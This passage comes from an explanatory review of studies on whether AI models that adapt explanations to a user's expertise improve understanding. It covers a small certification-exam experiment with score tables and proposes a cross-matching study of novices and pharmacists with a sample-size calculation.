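The biggest limitation is that these studies didn't test comprehension. "Understanding" in them means how confident readers felt, and August and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplified text can make people overconfident. A newcomer who reads a summary with half the findings removed may well understand everything in it but still know less about the paper than they think. The ELI-Why study of GPT-4's explanations also lacked a comprehension test.

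### An exam with an adapted assistant

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, measured performance as well as opinions. Participants used a business platform for managing customer data, and answered two sets of eight questions from its certification exams, with ten minutes for each set. For one set, they had an ordinary AI assistant. For the other, the assistant was also given their level of expertise and instructed to give novices more detail, examples and step-by-step directions, and experts concise answers with deeper knowledge and more jargon.

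Three experts took the exam without using the assistant, which left 13 participants. The scores cover only the questions on which those 13 used the assistant.

| Measure | Ordinary assistant | Adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score, everyone | 58.1% | 62.0% |
| Exam score, 5 novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Exam score, 4 intermediate users | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Exam score, 4 experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |
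| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| Ease of understanding the answers (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.46 |
| Fit with the user's expertise (1 to 5) | 3.00 | 2.92 |

Participants rated the adapted assistant as more helpful but harder to understand, and slightly less suited to their expertise. Their scores nevertheless rose by 3.9 points. One question out of eight is worth 12.5 points, so with 13 people this rise could easily be luck, as could the small differences in the ratings. The results are mainly useful as a warning that these measures can move in different directions even within one experiment.

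The participants also said how they arrived at each answer. With the adapted assistant, they found the answer directly in the response less often (23% of the time, down from 47%) and worked it out from the response more often (35%, up from 18%). Li and colleagues suggest that the adapted responses may have encouraged deeper thinking. But participants also guessed more often (42%, up from 35%), so the responses may instead have contained the answer less often.

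Time pressure seems to have affected what novices thought of the responses. Four of them later compared pairs of responses to their own questions without a time limit. They found the adapted response easier to understand in 12 of 14 comparisons (86%) and more helpful in 11 (79%). The researchers had picked questions on which the assistant had been helpful, so these figures probably overstate its performance. Still, a long explanation with examples could frustrate someone with a minute left to answer, even if it would be ideal for someone who wants to learn the subject.

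The exam doesn't show whether participants learned anything, because they had the assistant open while they answered and could copy a correct answer without understanding it. Wittwer and colleagues avoided this problem by having laypeople write down what they knew only after the conversation was over.

The study also shows how an assistant could misjudge what its users know. Novices tended to copy the wording of the exam, so their messages were longer than experts' (an average of 20 words, compared with 11) and contained more jargon. In the company's earlier data, both had been signs of expertise. The assistant in this experiment used an expertise level based on each person's job and experience, but an assistant that guessed the level from the messages might have given novices the answers meant for experts. When human experts overestimated what laypeople knew, the laypeople learned about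 a quarter less.

Engagement is another unreliable measure of understanding. Palta and others (2025) rated the expertise users showed in conversations with Bing Chat (now Copilot). Li and colleagues cite this study as evidence that adapting to users' expertise can increase their engagement. Users who engage more may be learning and want to know more. But if engagement is measured by how many messages they write, they may also be confused. Laypeople wrote back to the computer experts about twice as often when the explanations suited them badly.

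### A cross-matching test for a current model

August and colleagues gave people texts written for other audiences but didn't test what they had understood. Li and colleagues scored people's answers but never gave novices the responses meant for experts. A full cross-matching test has to do both, and researchers could run one on a current model like this:

1. Recruit 180 adults with no scientific training and 180 pharmacists.
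2. Choose 12 questions about medicines that leave both groups something to learn, such as how a newly approved drug works.
3. Ask the model each question in separate conversations, once for someone with no scientific training, once for a pharmacist and once without mentioning a listener. Collect several answers to each prompt so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad answer.
4. Remove the acknowledgments from every answer, then put a suitable one back for a random half of the readers in each group.
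5. Have each person read four answers written for their own group, four written for the other group and four written for nobody in particular, with only one answer to each question. Let them take as long as they like, and record the time.
6. The next day, without the answers in front of them, give everyone a quiz that requires them to use what they read. Someone who has read why antibiotics don't cure colds might have to say whether they would help with flu.

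Someone who hasn't seen the model's answers should write the quiz, so that it doesn't favor the wording or facts of one version. Pharmacists need harder questions than novices, but everyone in a group should take the same quiz. Comparing the tailored answers with the generic ones shows whether tailoring improves on the model's default. An answer written for pharmacists could easily be better for them than one written for novices, but no better than the generic answer.

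Readers should also rate how helpful each answer was, how well it suited them and how confident they are that they understood it. If adding a phrase like "As a pharmacist, you will know" raises these ratings but not the quiz scores, the experiment will directly measure how far readers mistake acknowledgment for adaptation. The acknowledgment should address the actual reader even when the explanation was written for the other group, so that it doesn't reveal the mismatch.

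The number of people depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

> people = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ expected difference)²

Here each person's score difference is their average on the four answers written for their own group minus their average on the four written for the other. If the two averages correlate at 0.5 and vary equally between people, the differences have the same standard deviation as the averages. A cautious guess at the effect is half the smaller effect in the meta-analysis, or about 0.21 standard deviations. The study would then need (2.8 ÷ 0.21)², or about 178 people, in each group.

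Those numbers are enough to test the benefit for novices and pharmacists separately. The comparison between readers who do and don't see acknowledgments is less sensitive, because each person sees only one style. With 180 people in each group, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. A pilot with a few dozen people could be used to check the assumed correlation and to find and remove any quiz questions that the pharmacists can answer before reading.
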